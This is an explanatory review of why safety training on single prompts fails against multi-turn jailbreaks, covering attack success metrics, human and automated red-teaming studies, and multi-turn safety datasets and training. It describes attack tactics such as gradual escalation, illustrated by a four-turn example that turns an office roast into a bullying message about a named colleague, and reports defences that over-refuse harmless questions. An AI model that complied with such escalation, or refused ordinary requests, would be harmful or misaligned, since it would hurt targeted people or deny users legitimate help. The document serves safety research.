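# Why safety training on single prompts fails in multi-turn conversations, and whether multi-turn training data fixes it

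## How models are taught to refuse, and what a conversation changes

A large language model is a program that continues text. To turn one into a chatbot, developers train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Part of this training, called safety training, teaches it to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse.

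Developers mostly teach and test refusals in single-turn exchanges, which have one user message and one reply. But people often use chatbots in multi-turn conversations, where later messages build on what came before. The difference matters because models that refuse a harmful request made outright often comply once a user spreads the same goal over several turns, as Li, Li and colleagues observe in *TRACE* (2026).

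### Supervised examples and preference pairs

Safety training usually starts with supervised examples. Each example pairs a request with the reply the developer wants, which is a refusal if the request is harmful and an ordinary answer if it is harmless. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that reply more likely given the request.

Preference pairs usually come next. Each record contains a request x, a preferred safe reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of making such records. The first paired a refusal written by a person with the partly trained model's answer. The second, which the developers adopted, replaced the human refusal with one the model wrote after a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) led it to decline.

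A common method for learning from these records is direct preference optimisation. It keeps a frozen copy of the model, π₀, as a reference, and changes the model π so as to reduce

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability of reply y given request x, β is a positive constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first inner logarithm measures how far training has raised the probability of the safe reply, and the second does the same for the rejected reply. The loss falls as the first grows relative to the second. The request x could be a whole conversation instead of a single message, but the developer chooses it in advance, and the model being trained usually doesn't write any of it.

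In Olmo 3, a model whose training data the Allen Institute for AI publishes, three safety datasets supplied about 110,000 of the 2.1 million supervised examples and about 27,000 of the 150,000 preference pairs, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). The effect on single prompts is large. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that before any of this training, the 7-billion-parameter version gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench test set. The supervised stage lowered that to 3.0%. The preference stage raised it, perhaps because most of its pairs served other aims, and a last stage of reinforcement learning (training on scored outputs) undid only part of the rise, leaving the finished chat model at 3.9%.

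A model that refused everything would score even better, so developers also train on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and watch for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. OpenAI has moved away from training models to either answer or refuse. Its paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gives credit for any help the reply safely provides. A model trained this way may refuse the dangerous part of a request and answer the rest, so a test has to examine what the model wrote as well as whether it refused.

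### Why the data consist mostly of isolated prompts

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets released by December 2024. The most common format was the chat-style prompt, such as a question or an instruction, used in 88 of them. Only six datasets consisted of good exchanges between users and models, made for training. BeaverTails, one of the large collections that *Defensive M2S* (2026) lists, holds 333,000 question-and-answer pairs. Two established training sets for models that also take images, listed in *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), are likewise entirely single-turn, with 30,000 and 100,788 examples. The multi-turn sets in that paper's comparison range from 2,000 to about 30,000 dialogues, and several are tests rather than training sets.

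Cost explains much of the reliance on single prompts. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that real conversations are expensive to collect on a large scale and that simulated users are hard to get right. Single prompts are also easier to label, since a reviewer has no earlier turns to read. Developers have begun to add conversations, and the recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025) includes multi-turn preference data. However, the stated purpose of that data was to make the model better at interaction, and *TurnWise* still describes open recipes of this kind as primarily single-turn.

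Gao, Zhan and colleagues explain in *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) that most preference methods also treat every task as single-turn. When the data contain a conversation, developers commonly treat everything up to the last user message as fixed context and train the model only on the final reply. Hu and colleagues note that much multi-turn safety data comes from splitting up one harmful request beforehand or filling in fixed templates, so the simulated attacker cannot react to what the model says.

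### The conversation as a growing history

Write u_t for the user's message at turn t and a_t for the model's reply. The model produces a_t from the whole history up to that point:

h_t = (u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, ..., a_{t−1}, u_t)

At the first turn, the history is just the first message, which is the case single-turn training covers. From the second turn on, the history also includes the model's own earlier replies.

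Suppose, for example, that a user wants a cruel message about a colleague, Martin, who gets nervous and loses his place when he gives presentations. If the user asks outright for something that will humiliate Martin in the team's group chat, a chatbot with ordinary safety training declines, because the target and the aim are both in one sentence. The user could instead spread the request over four turns.

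| Turn | What the user asks for | Read alone | Read with the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advice on what makes an office roast funny | Harmless | Harmless |
| 2 | A short, affectionate roast of Martin, who loses his place when he presents | A friendly joke about a colleague | The advice now has a named target |
| 3 | The same text with sharper jokes and no compliments | An editing request about an unknown text | The user is removing what made the roast kind |
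| 4 | Two lines of it for the team's group chat, ending on how little anyone would miss him | Unkind, but about nobody in particular | The message the user wanted from the start |

This is gradual escalation, moving over several turns from harmless questions to a harmful request. Only the fourth message looks doubtful by itself, and it does not identify the victim. The model wrote the jokes itself, and the last two messages only ask it to edit them. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in real attacks, where each prompt may look harmless while the accumulated context steers the model, and the model may have accepted part of the request's framing by the time the request becomes explicit. Programs can now hold such conversations automatically, but people also do it well. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes a collection of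 537 jailbreak conversations that humans wrote.

The example also shows that training on a fixed list of prompts leaves out the histories a model helps to create. The history at turn 4 exists only because the model agreed to sharpen the jokes at turn 3. If it had kept the compliments, it would have faced a different history, and perhaps a different next message from the user. The histories a model faces therefore depend partly on its own replies, and they change as training changes the model.

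Gao and colleagues call the result covariate shift, meaning that inputs in training and in use follow different distributions. This shift also affects conversational training data if another model wrote the earlier replies. Li and colleagues prove that two models can have identical losses on the preference data and still differ as widely as possible in how many unsafe replies they give over a conversation. A low loss therefore guarantees nothing about a model's behavior on new conversation histories without an assumption about how training carries over to them.

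Training on single prompts does not guarantee that a model will refuse after a conversation history it has never seen. But models do generalise, so a refusal learned from single prompts may carry over to a conversation that ends with the same request, though how far it carries over has to be tested.

In ordinary chat, models can answer a request less well when it comes after other turns. Graf and colleagues gave models the same final request on its own and after several related turns, and had another model compare the two replies. GPT-5 Chat's reply within the conversation won 40.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. They then continued the supervised training of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with 10,000 synthetic conversations. This raised its win rate from 30.1% to 42.9%, but its score on a single-turn test of instruction-following fell from 81.3 to 76.7. These results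 concern the quality of answers to harmless requests. They make it plausible that conversational data would help with refusals, but do not show that it does.

### Attack success rate and its two traps

Researchers usually report resistance to jailbreaks as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, for which a judge marks the attack as successful. The judge is the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as harmful.

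The usual list of goals comes from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text only. They fall into seven categories, among them cybercrime, misinformation, and harassment and bullying, where the message about Martin would belong. For a behaviour y and N test inputs x_1, ..., x_N, the rate is

attack success rate = (1/N) Σ c(f(x_i), y)

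where f(x_i) is the model's reply and c equals 1 if the judge counts it as an instance of the behaviour and 0 if not. A reply counts when the model clearly tries to do what the behaviour describes, even if it does so badly. Harmful computer code with errors in it is still a success for the attacker.

The list is still in use, and plain requests from it now mostly fail. The October 2026 study *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag) tested eight open models on 200 of these requests in English, with GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B as judge. Between 0% and 13% of the requests succeeded, depending on the model. None succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, but that model also refused 31.8% of a set of look-alikes meant to be harmless, which the researchers had built from the same templates in 60 languages. Human reviewers thought some of the look-alikes were not harmless, so the true over-refusal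 rate may be lower.

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per attempt or per goal. If an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts, and the attacker can try 392 times but needs only one success, the chance of reaching the goal is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) critique in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A research team had reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on Llama 2 13B Chat, but it drew 392 replies for each goal with its own method and only one with the rival's. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with the randomness of its output turned up. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests, whereas an earlier study had reported 31% for a single try. Some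 of the 160 requests were barely harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), which inflates both numbers, but the increase from 31% to 83% comes largely from repetition.

This confusion is especially likely with multi-turn attacks. Each turn gives the attacker another chance, and many attack programs also go back and rephrase messages the model refused. Comparing their success rate per goal with that of a single prompt sent once mixes the effect of conversation with the effect of repeated attempts.

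The choice of judge can move the figure just as much. An older measure, from a test set called AdvBench, mainly looked for the stock phrases of a refusal. On a sample of replies that people had labelled by hand, Mazeika and colleagues found that it agreed with the human labels about 70% of the time, against 93% for the judge model they trained for HarmBench. Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead when its errors fall unevenly. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

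reported rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

Two equally safe models can get different scores from a judge that is about equally accurate on both. For example, suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time against each model, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. If it catches 76% of the successful attacks on the first model and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, it reports a success rate of 46%. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second model, it reports 60%, which makes the second model look less safe.

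Conversations make the judge's task harder. A judge that sees only the last reply to Martin's colleague might accept its two unkind lines about an unnamed man as banter, but would have much better grounds to call them bullying if it saw all four turns.

The obvious remedy for the mismatch between training and use is to add conversations to the training data. This may make models refuse harmful requests as reliably in conversations as they do on single prompts, or they may still fail on tactics and kinds of input that the new data leave out.

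## What human red-teamers found when they were allowed several turns

The usual starting point for this question is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), published in August 2024 by Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. In the study, experienced red-teamers, people who attack models to find their weaknesses, tried to jailbreak four well-defended models in ordinary conversations. They succeeded far more often than automated attacks limited to a single message. Because the comparison changed both the attacker and the number of turns, it doesn't show how much each contributed, and later work has only partly separated the two.

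### How the experiment worked

The red-teamers tried to elicit 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, excluding those about copyright. Misinformation, illegal activity and cybercrime each had more than 50 behaviours, while the harassment and bullying category had 21.

All four targets were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, each with a further defence added to its ordinary safety training. RR and CYGNET disrupt the model's internal activity when harmful content starts to appear. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains the model to stay safe despite disturbances to its internal activity. DERTA teaches the model to switch to a refusal even partway through a harmful reply.

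Most of the red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before release. Like ordinary chat users, they saw only the model's replies, though they could choose between three settings for the randomness of its output. Each had up to 30 minutes per behaviour and could send any number of messages in that time.

If the first red-teamer got only part of an answer, a second tried without seeing the earlier attempt. A reviewer then checked every claimed success. When the reviewer rejected one, a third red-teamer tried, and another reviewer checked that attempt. Finally, GPT-4o had to classify the reply as harmful for the attempt to count.

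For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks, with default settings, on the three defences whose models were openly available. Four of the attacks needed only the model's output, and two also used its internal parameters, which chat users cannot see. They also reported a combined rate, which counts a behaviour as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Human success rate | Six programs combined | Best single program | Mean time for a human success |
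|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (its makers' figure) | 0% (its makers' figure) | 16.5 minutes |

All these rates are per behaviour. On the three open defences, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the combined programs. The 70-point gap for CYGNET is less reliable than the others because the 0% comes from its makers' tests, which may have used a different system prompt. The human figure for CYGNET is 169 of the 240 behaviours. Li and colleagues excluded another 17 that red-teamers elicited only after triggering the defence, because the public chat window would have ended the conversation at that point.

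The mean times are a poor measure of how hard each defence was to break, because they cover only successful attempts and nobody could take longer than half an hour. RR, for example, had the lowest human success rate but one of the shortest mean times.

Differences in judging do not explain the gap either. Both kinds of attack counted as successful only if a person and GPT-4o agreed, and the human attacks usually faced more checks. For the automated attacks, GPT-4o screened the replies first, and a person then had to confirm each success. People reviewed the human attacks first, and GPT-4o then rejected between 6% and 12% of the successes they had accepted.

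### What the red-teamers did with their turns

Of the successful HarmBench attacks, 91.62% took more than one turn, but this figure doesn't measure how many escalated gradually. A red-teamer who met a refusal and then succeeded with a different wording would also have used more than one turn. The red-teamers labelled each success with its main tactic, choosing from seven, and only one of these amounts to gradual escalation. It worked against all four defences, but so did disguising the harmful content and asking for it directly.

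The red-teamers' comments on each defence suggest that a long conversation history could also hinder them. RR blocked harmful content by producing nonsense, and once it had done so, they usually had to start again or return to an earlier point. LAT tended to keep refusing after its first refusal. With DERTA and CYGNET, however, they could often bring the model back to the subject after it had refused. Part of the benefit of having 30 minutes was therefore that they could start a new conversation when one was going badly.

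Several red-teamers also complained that the defences interfered with harmless requests. One reported that RR could break down over a general question about what doctors do, because the answer was likely to mention disease. The study did not measure over-refusal, so it is unclear how much of RR's relatively low attack success rate came from blocking harmless requests as well.

Li and colleagues ran a smaller test on machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model instead of training the model to withhold it. They applied one unlearning method to the same Llama model and asked red-teamers to recover answers to 43 biosecurity questions. The red-teamers had no technical training in the subject and found 30 minutes too short, so the researchers lifted the limit and stopped after 240 hours of work in total. The red-teamers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points (11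 questions) higher than that of the six programs combined, and 39.6 points higher than that of the best single program. Successes took 20.5 minutes on average, and 85.7% needed more than one turn. Even with the extra time, red-teamers did worse here than against any of the HarmBench defences.

### The published conversations

The team released the successful attacks as a dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, which contains 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, an average of between five and six each. Each conversation is listed with its main tactic, the time it took, the randomness setting and a note from the red-teamer. Before release, the researchers removed many conversations about biology, chemistry and computer security, and deleted all the models' replies. Li and colleagues explain on Scale's website that users have to apply for access and that the licence prohibits commercial use.

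The dataset has become a common test for other models, but it contains only attacks that worked on some model, so researchers can't use it to measure how often a tactic fails. It also omits the models' replies, so a researcher who replays a conversation must have the new model write its own while the user's messages stay fixed. If the new model refuses at the second turn, the user's next message is still written as though it had agreed, whereas a live red-teamer would have changed approach.

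### Whether the turns or the people made the difference

The human result is enough to decide whether to rely on one of these defences, because real attackers are people and chat products let them write several messages. A few people needed less than half an hour to break models that had looked almost immune. For this decision, it doesn't matter whether they succeeded because they were human or because they had several turns.

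The right remedy depends on why the human red-teamers succeeded. If they succeeded because the conversation changed how the model responded, training on conversations might fix the problem. If they succeeded because they were more inventive than the automated attacks, they might have found single messages that worked just as well, and the new training data would miss the cause. Li and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a one-to-one comparison. They suggest follow-up experiments that limit red-teamers to a single turn or condense successful conversations into a single message.

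The first of these would be simple to set up. The same red-teamers would have the same 30 minutes per behaviour, but the chat would reset after every message. They could still use their ingenuity and make many attempts, so the only thing removed would be the conversation history. No one appears to have published this experiment.

The original data give only a weak estimate of how often people can succeed in one turn. About 8% of the successful HarmBench attacks took a single message. If these were spread evenly over the defences, which the paper does not report, people broke RR with one message on about 4% of the behaviours and LAT on about 6%. Those rates are close to the best program's on each defence. But they are a minimum, because the red-teamers could send more messages and had no reason to put everything into the first.

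The study also didn't have human red-teamers test the original Llama model without the extra defences, so we can't tell how much those defences helped against human attacks. One red-teamer found LAT only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3.

The automated attacks were easy to outdo. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, including Circuit Breakers, the method behind RR, with programs adapted to each one. A program that learned from its failures through reinforcement learning reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, where the six programs of 2024 had together reached 8.3%. Unlike a chat user, this program could see the probability the model assigned to a harmful reply, and it also had a description of the defence. But it worked by improving single prompts, so prompts that defeat the defence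 in one turn evidently exist, and the older programs had failed to find them.

### Merging the conversations into one prompt

In the other follow-up, *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) replayed the Scale conversations on four models. They also merged the user's messages from each conversation into a single prompt, using three formats. GPT-4o scored the replies for harm from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a score of 0.25 or more as a successful attack, a threshold they chose to match the judgement of two safety experts.

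| Model | Success as a conversation | Success as one prompt | Top score as a conversation | Top score as one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 39.3% | 33.0–44.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 31.7% | 15.6–22.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 16.0% | 10.1–11.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 13.6% | 12.1–13.8% |

The single prompt had the higher success rate in six of the 12 comparisons (three formats on each of four models), and it led by about two points on average. Ha and colleagues report an advantage of up to 17.5 points, but they count only the best of the three formats for each conversation, which gives the single prompt three attempts to the conversation's one.

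However, conversations produced more of the most harmful replies, those with the top score of 1, than single merged prompts did in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and the difference was large on GPT-4o mini. The judging may have favoured the merged prompts, because GPT-4o, the judge, was given only the last reply of each conversation, whereas the reply to a merged prompt answered all of the user's messages at once.

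So these attacks worked mostly because of their wording, and the back-and-forth was often unnecessary once the messages existed. But the red-teamers wrote those messages in live conversations, guided by the model's replies, so a conversation could still be the easiest way to discover an attack that later works as a single prompt. The merged formats may also have helped disguise the attacks. If so, they succeeded partly because of a separate weakness in how models handle long, structured prompts.

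### Programs that converse, and people who cannot

Language models can now carry out multi-turn attacks too, which helps to show how much depends on having a human attacker. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), a later Scale AI study, tested such attackers on 200 HarmBench behaviours. An attacker built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded against GPT-4o on 97.5% of them, which the researchers describe as equal to expert red-teamers. The best attacker succeeded on 60.5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most robust models they tested.

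These attackers could hold repeated conversations about the same goal, learn from the failed ones and change strategy, so their success rates are the share of goals they achieved after many attempts. People had also written some of the strategies, which helped most clearly against the more robust models. Still, the results make it hard to argue that only a person can do what Scale's red-teamers did. The results don't show how much the extra turns contributed, because the same attackers weren't also tested with only one message.

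Human attackers have also been tested without a conversation. Nasr and colleagues held a public competition in indirect prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent will read while it works for someone else, such as an email or a file. The competition had more than 500 participants, and the study compared people with an automated search in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries for each.

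Much of that lead came from pooling the efforts of many people. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. People may also have put more effort into some scenarios than others, while the program had only one run at each. An individual expert's advantage over a good program was therefore small in this setting, where neither could converse with the model. In the Scale study, no more than three people attacked any one behaviour, so pooling so many people's efforts cannot explain the human lead there.

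Programs have since outperformed people on at least one test of this kind. GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models, succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. Human skill was scarce when Scale ran its study, and the six programs from 2024 no longer fairly represent automated attackers.

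### Red-teaming of newer models

The largest human red-teaming exercises since 2024 have mostly concerned AI agents and hidden instructions, not conversations that lead gradually to harm, but they confirm that people keep finding weaknesses in newer models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (July 2025) reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every model eventually showed every behaviour the attackers were after. When the researchers tested models on a selected set of the attacks, one query was enough to produce 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and ten queries produced nearly all of them in most models.

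*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes another competition, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, including members of the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. They succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of all attempts, or 12.8% of the attacks they chose to submit for judging. Neither rate is comparable with Scale's 51.7% to 87.9%, because Scale measured success per goal and allowed many messages for each.

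A smaller study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), comes closer to Scale's setting. In sessions of about 45 minutes, 20 people from groups that face stereotyping tried to draw harmful output from a language model, and 52 of their 82 attacks succeeded. The attacks averaged 6.7 turns and ranged from 1 to 26. This suggests that success over several turns doesn't require a professional team, at least for this kind of harm. Like the Scale study, this study had no group limited to one message.

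Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model protected by guardrail models, which are separate classifiers that check inputs and outputs. The attackers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that could get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the system defended against such jailbreaks through thousands of hours of red-teaming. This does not contradict Scale's result, because finding a universal jailbreak is much harder than getting one harmful reply to one request. Anthropic also tested a whole system, whereas Scale tested the effect of training on the model itself.

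*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tested more than 500 attacker-target model pairs, using attacks that imitate human red-teamers, and found that success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Scale's red-teamers attacked a model with 8 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, so their success rates may not carry over to much stronger models.

A lower success rate in a newer exercise also would not prove that models had improved, because Scale's red-teamers and the participants in later competitions differed in their instructions, time, pay, targets and the number of turns they could use. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found time limits ranging from 30 minutes, as in the Scale study, to two weeks. They then ran 22,500 simulated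 attacks on five open models, using the same attacking model and method and changing only the instructions. Instructions that contained examples were associated with higher success rates, and those that defined the harm were associated with lower ones.

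## The view that conversations were missing from the training data

The simplest explanation for these failures is that developers left multi-turn conversations out of safety training, so models learned to refuse harmful requests only in single prompts. On this view, the training method works, and developers only need to add conversations that drift towards harm, with refusals in the right places.

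Models do seem weaker in the kind of conversation missing from their training data. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, compares conversations with single prompts aimed at the same harmful goals. Although the single prompts were themselves jailbreaks, written by a program, the conversations succeeded more often, and longer ones more often than shorter ones. The researchers grouped the conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, so each had probably worked on some model before, which may bias the comparison in their favour.

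*LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024) tests the remedy more directly. It uses Circuit Breakers, the defence behind RR in Scale's study, to train one version of Llama 3 8B Instruct on single prompts and another on conversations. The version trained on conversations resisted multi-turn attacks better, but training on single prompts also greatly reduced the attack's success rate, so something learned from single prompts carried over to conversations.

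### How developers build a multi-turn safety dataset

The first step is to generate attack conversations from a list of harmful goals. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* took 600 harmful instructions from the Circuit Breakers training data, after filtering out any that overlapped with HarmBench. Its attack program, ActorAttack (later renamed ActorBreaker), looks for people and things connected with a harmful goal, then plans a series of questions leading from one of them towards the goal. The attacking model can write both sides of the conversation by guessing the target's replies. The resulting dataset, SafeMTData, contains 1,680 conversations. Li and colleagues note in *TRACE* that it is still in use, but they train only on single prompts because they blame the training objective rather than a lack of conversations in the data.

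Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, built a much larger dataset, XGuard-Train, from 10,000 harmful goals. For each goal, a planning model wrote two to five plans, each with an invented user, a situation and an outline of the conversation. A second model carried out the plans against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. A judge scored every reply from 1 to 5, and when the score dropped, the program rewrote the second model's last message and tried again. This produced 30,695 conversations with an average of 5.1 turns.

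The developers then replace harmful replies with safe ones. For SafeMTData, a judge model found the first harmful reply in each conversation, and the researchers replaced it with a refusal. For XGuard-Train, a model read the goal, the conversation and the unsafe answer, then wrote a reply that declined, explained why and fit the conversation so far. The position of the refusal affects what the trained model learns. If the judge flagged the conversation about Martin only at turn 4, the corrected example would still show the model sharpening the jokes at turn 3.

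The training data also includes ordinary conversations. If every long conversation in it ended in a refusal, the model could learn to refuse any long conversation. Rahman and colleagues therefore combined the attack conversations with TuluMix, a general collection of instructions and answers. Hu and colleagues, who made the dataset for SaFeR-Steer, also generated harmless conversations in much the same way as the harmful ones, which makes length and style less useful for telling the two apart.

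Finally, the developers fine-tune the model, meaning that they continue its training on the new mixture. For supervised examples, training reduces

loss = −log π(a*_t | h_t)

averaged over the examples, where a*_t is the safe reply at turn t and h_t is the history before it. This is ordinary supervised training with a conversation in place of the single request. But GPT-4o and the other two targets wrote the earlier replies in XGuard-Train, so some covariate shift remains when another model trains on it.

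### Each dataset works best against its own attack

Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on three data mixtures and attacked each version with X-Teaming, the program that had generated XGuard-Train. According to the paper's text, the attack succeeded on 80.5% of goals after training on TuluMix alone, 49.1% when the mixture included SafeMTData, and 22.6% when it included XGuard-Train. GPT-4o judged whether the attacks succeeded, and by default the program could try ten plans for each goal.

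The paper's results table, which also appears on the *𝕏-Teaming* project page, lists much higher attack success rates for the two safety-trained versions than the text does. The table marks these rates as coming from a stronger attack, with 50 plans per goal and up to 10 turns instead of 7. The lower rates in the text probably come from the default settings. If so, the attack failed on most goals against the model trained on XGuard-Train when the program had 10 plans, but succeeded on about half of them when it had 50.

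| Model and training data | X-Teaming | ActorAttack | Single-prompt jailbreaks (DAN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TuluMix only | 80.5% | 44.0% | 2.3% |
| with SafeMTData | 93.7% (stronger attack); 49.1% in the text | 8.9% | 11.3% |
| with XGuard-Train | 52.2% (stronger attack); 22.6% in the text | 18.9% | 8.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TuluMix only | 79.2% | 21.4% | 1.0% |
| with SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% | 4.3% |
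| with XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% | 1.6% |

On both models, each dataset gave the best protection against the attack that had generated it. Rahman and colleagues suggest that SafeMTData is over-optimised for ActorAttack, but the same reasoning applies to their own dataset, which was generated with X-Teaming.

Protection against the other program's attack was uneven. XGuard-Train more than halved ActorAttack's success rate on Llama but lowered it by only three points on Qwen. SafeMTData barely changed X-Teaming's success rate on Qwen. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B Instruct, ActorAttack succeeded on 79.0% of goals against the original model and 21.4% against a model trained on SafeMTData. The success rate of Crescendo, another program that escalates gradually, fell from 60.0% to 12.0%, while X-Teaming's rose from 85.5% to 91.8%. The 79.0% and 60.0% figures also appear in *LLMs know their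 vulnerabilities*, so the before and after rates may come from different sets of runs.

Anyone who holds this view therefore has to specify which kinds of conversations were missing. SafeMTData contains many conversations that escalate gradually, but models trained on it still failed against a program that escalated differently. XGuard-Train has more varied attack plans, which may be why training on it generalized better on Llama. But Rahman and colleagues trained on 14,000 of its conversations, over eight times as many as SafeMTData contains, so the larger amount of data could also be the reason.

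The new data also lowered Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70% to 33% with SafeMTData and to 63% with XGuard-Train. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed.

### Training on conversations as they unfold

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, trained an attacking model and its target in alternation instead of collecting a fixed dataset. In each of three rounds, the attacker held conversations of up to five turns with the current target, working from 600 harmful goals, and both models then learned from the results. The conversation histories therefore came from the target's own behaviour and changed as it improved. The training also included 1,000 harmless prompts per round.

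Guo and colleagues judge a reply by where it leads. At a given history h, they take two possible replies, r and r′, let the conversation continue from each, and score the endings for safety and helpfulness. Training reduces

loss = ( (1/η) [ log( π_new(r|h) / π_old(r|h) ) − log( π_new(r′|h) / π_old(r′|h) ) ] − [ R(end) − R(end′) ] )²

Here π_old is the model before the update, π_new is the model in training, η is a positive constant and R is the score of an ending. As in direct preference optimisation, the first bracket measures how far the model has shifted towards r and away from r′. The loss is zero when that shift, divided by η, equals the difference between the scores of the two endings. Sharpening the jokes about Martin at turn 3 would score badly under this rule if it usually led to the message at turn 4, even if turn 3 looked acceptable on its own.

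After three rounds, the attacker's success rate on 200 AdvBench goals fell from 74.5% to 23.5% for Zephyr 7B and from 50.5% to 24.0% for Llama 2 7B Chat, with GPT-4o as judge. General ability hardly changed. The effect on over-refusal is unclear, because the paper's results table shows fewer mistaken refusals after training but its text reports a 5.62% increase.

SaFeR-Steer, which Hu and colleagues published in April 2026, extends the approach to models that take images. The researchers expanded single prompts into conversations of up to ten turns, and first trained the model on 12,934 of them with safe replies. They then used reinforcement learning on another 2,000, in which a tutor model scored each reply and wrote the next attack in response to it. The reward for a whole conversation is

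R = λ × (lowest turn reward) + (1 − λ) × (average turn reward)

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ at one half, a conversation with three replies worth 0.9 and one worth 0.1 has an average of 0.7 but earns only 0.4. One bad reply thus costs far more than it would in a plain average.

The table shows the safety pass rates for Qwen2.5-VL 3B, averaged over five test sets in each setting.

| Training | Single prompts | Conversations |
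|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 48.3% | 12.6% |
| TIS (single prompts) | 73.2% | 26.9% |
| SPA-VL (single prompts) | 73.5% | 23.8% |
| SaFeR-VLM (single prompts) | 72.0% | 32.4% |
| Supervised conversations only | 79.9% | 41.6% |
| SaFeR-Steer in full | 81.8% | 55.6% |

Single-turn training carried over to conversations in part for TIS and SPA-VL. Their scores dropped from about 73% to about 25%, but the original model's score dropped too, and both still scored about twice as high as it did in conversations. Hu and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they read the drop as a failure of single-turn training to carry over.

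The two columns also use different pass rules. The judge, GPT-5-nano, rates safety from −3 to 3. A single reply passes only with a 3, while a conversation passes if its replies average at least 2.8. Suppose a model has a 73% chance of scoring 3 on every reply, whatever came before. It would score 3 on every reply in only 15% of six-turn conversations. The rule also allows one of the six replies to score 2, so the pass rate would be 49% if the model never scored below 2. The observed rates fall between 15% and 49%, so the scoring alone could explain much of the drop. This is only a rough check, since the opening turns are often harmless and should be easier to pass.

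A response can also fail this test without being harmful. The judge gives a 2 to a correct refusal that lectures the user, and a 3 only to one that is firm, neutral and concise.

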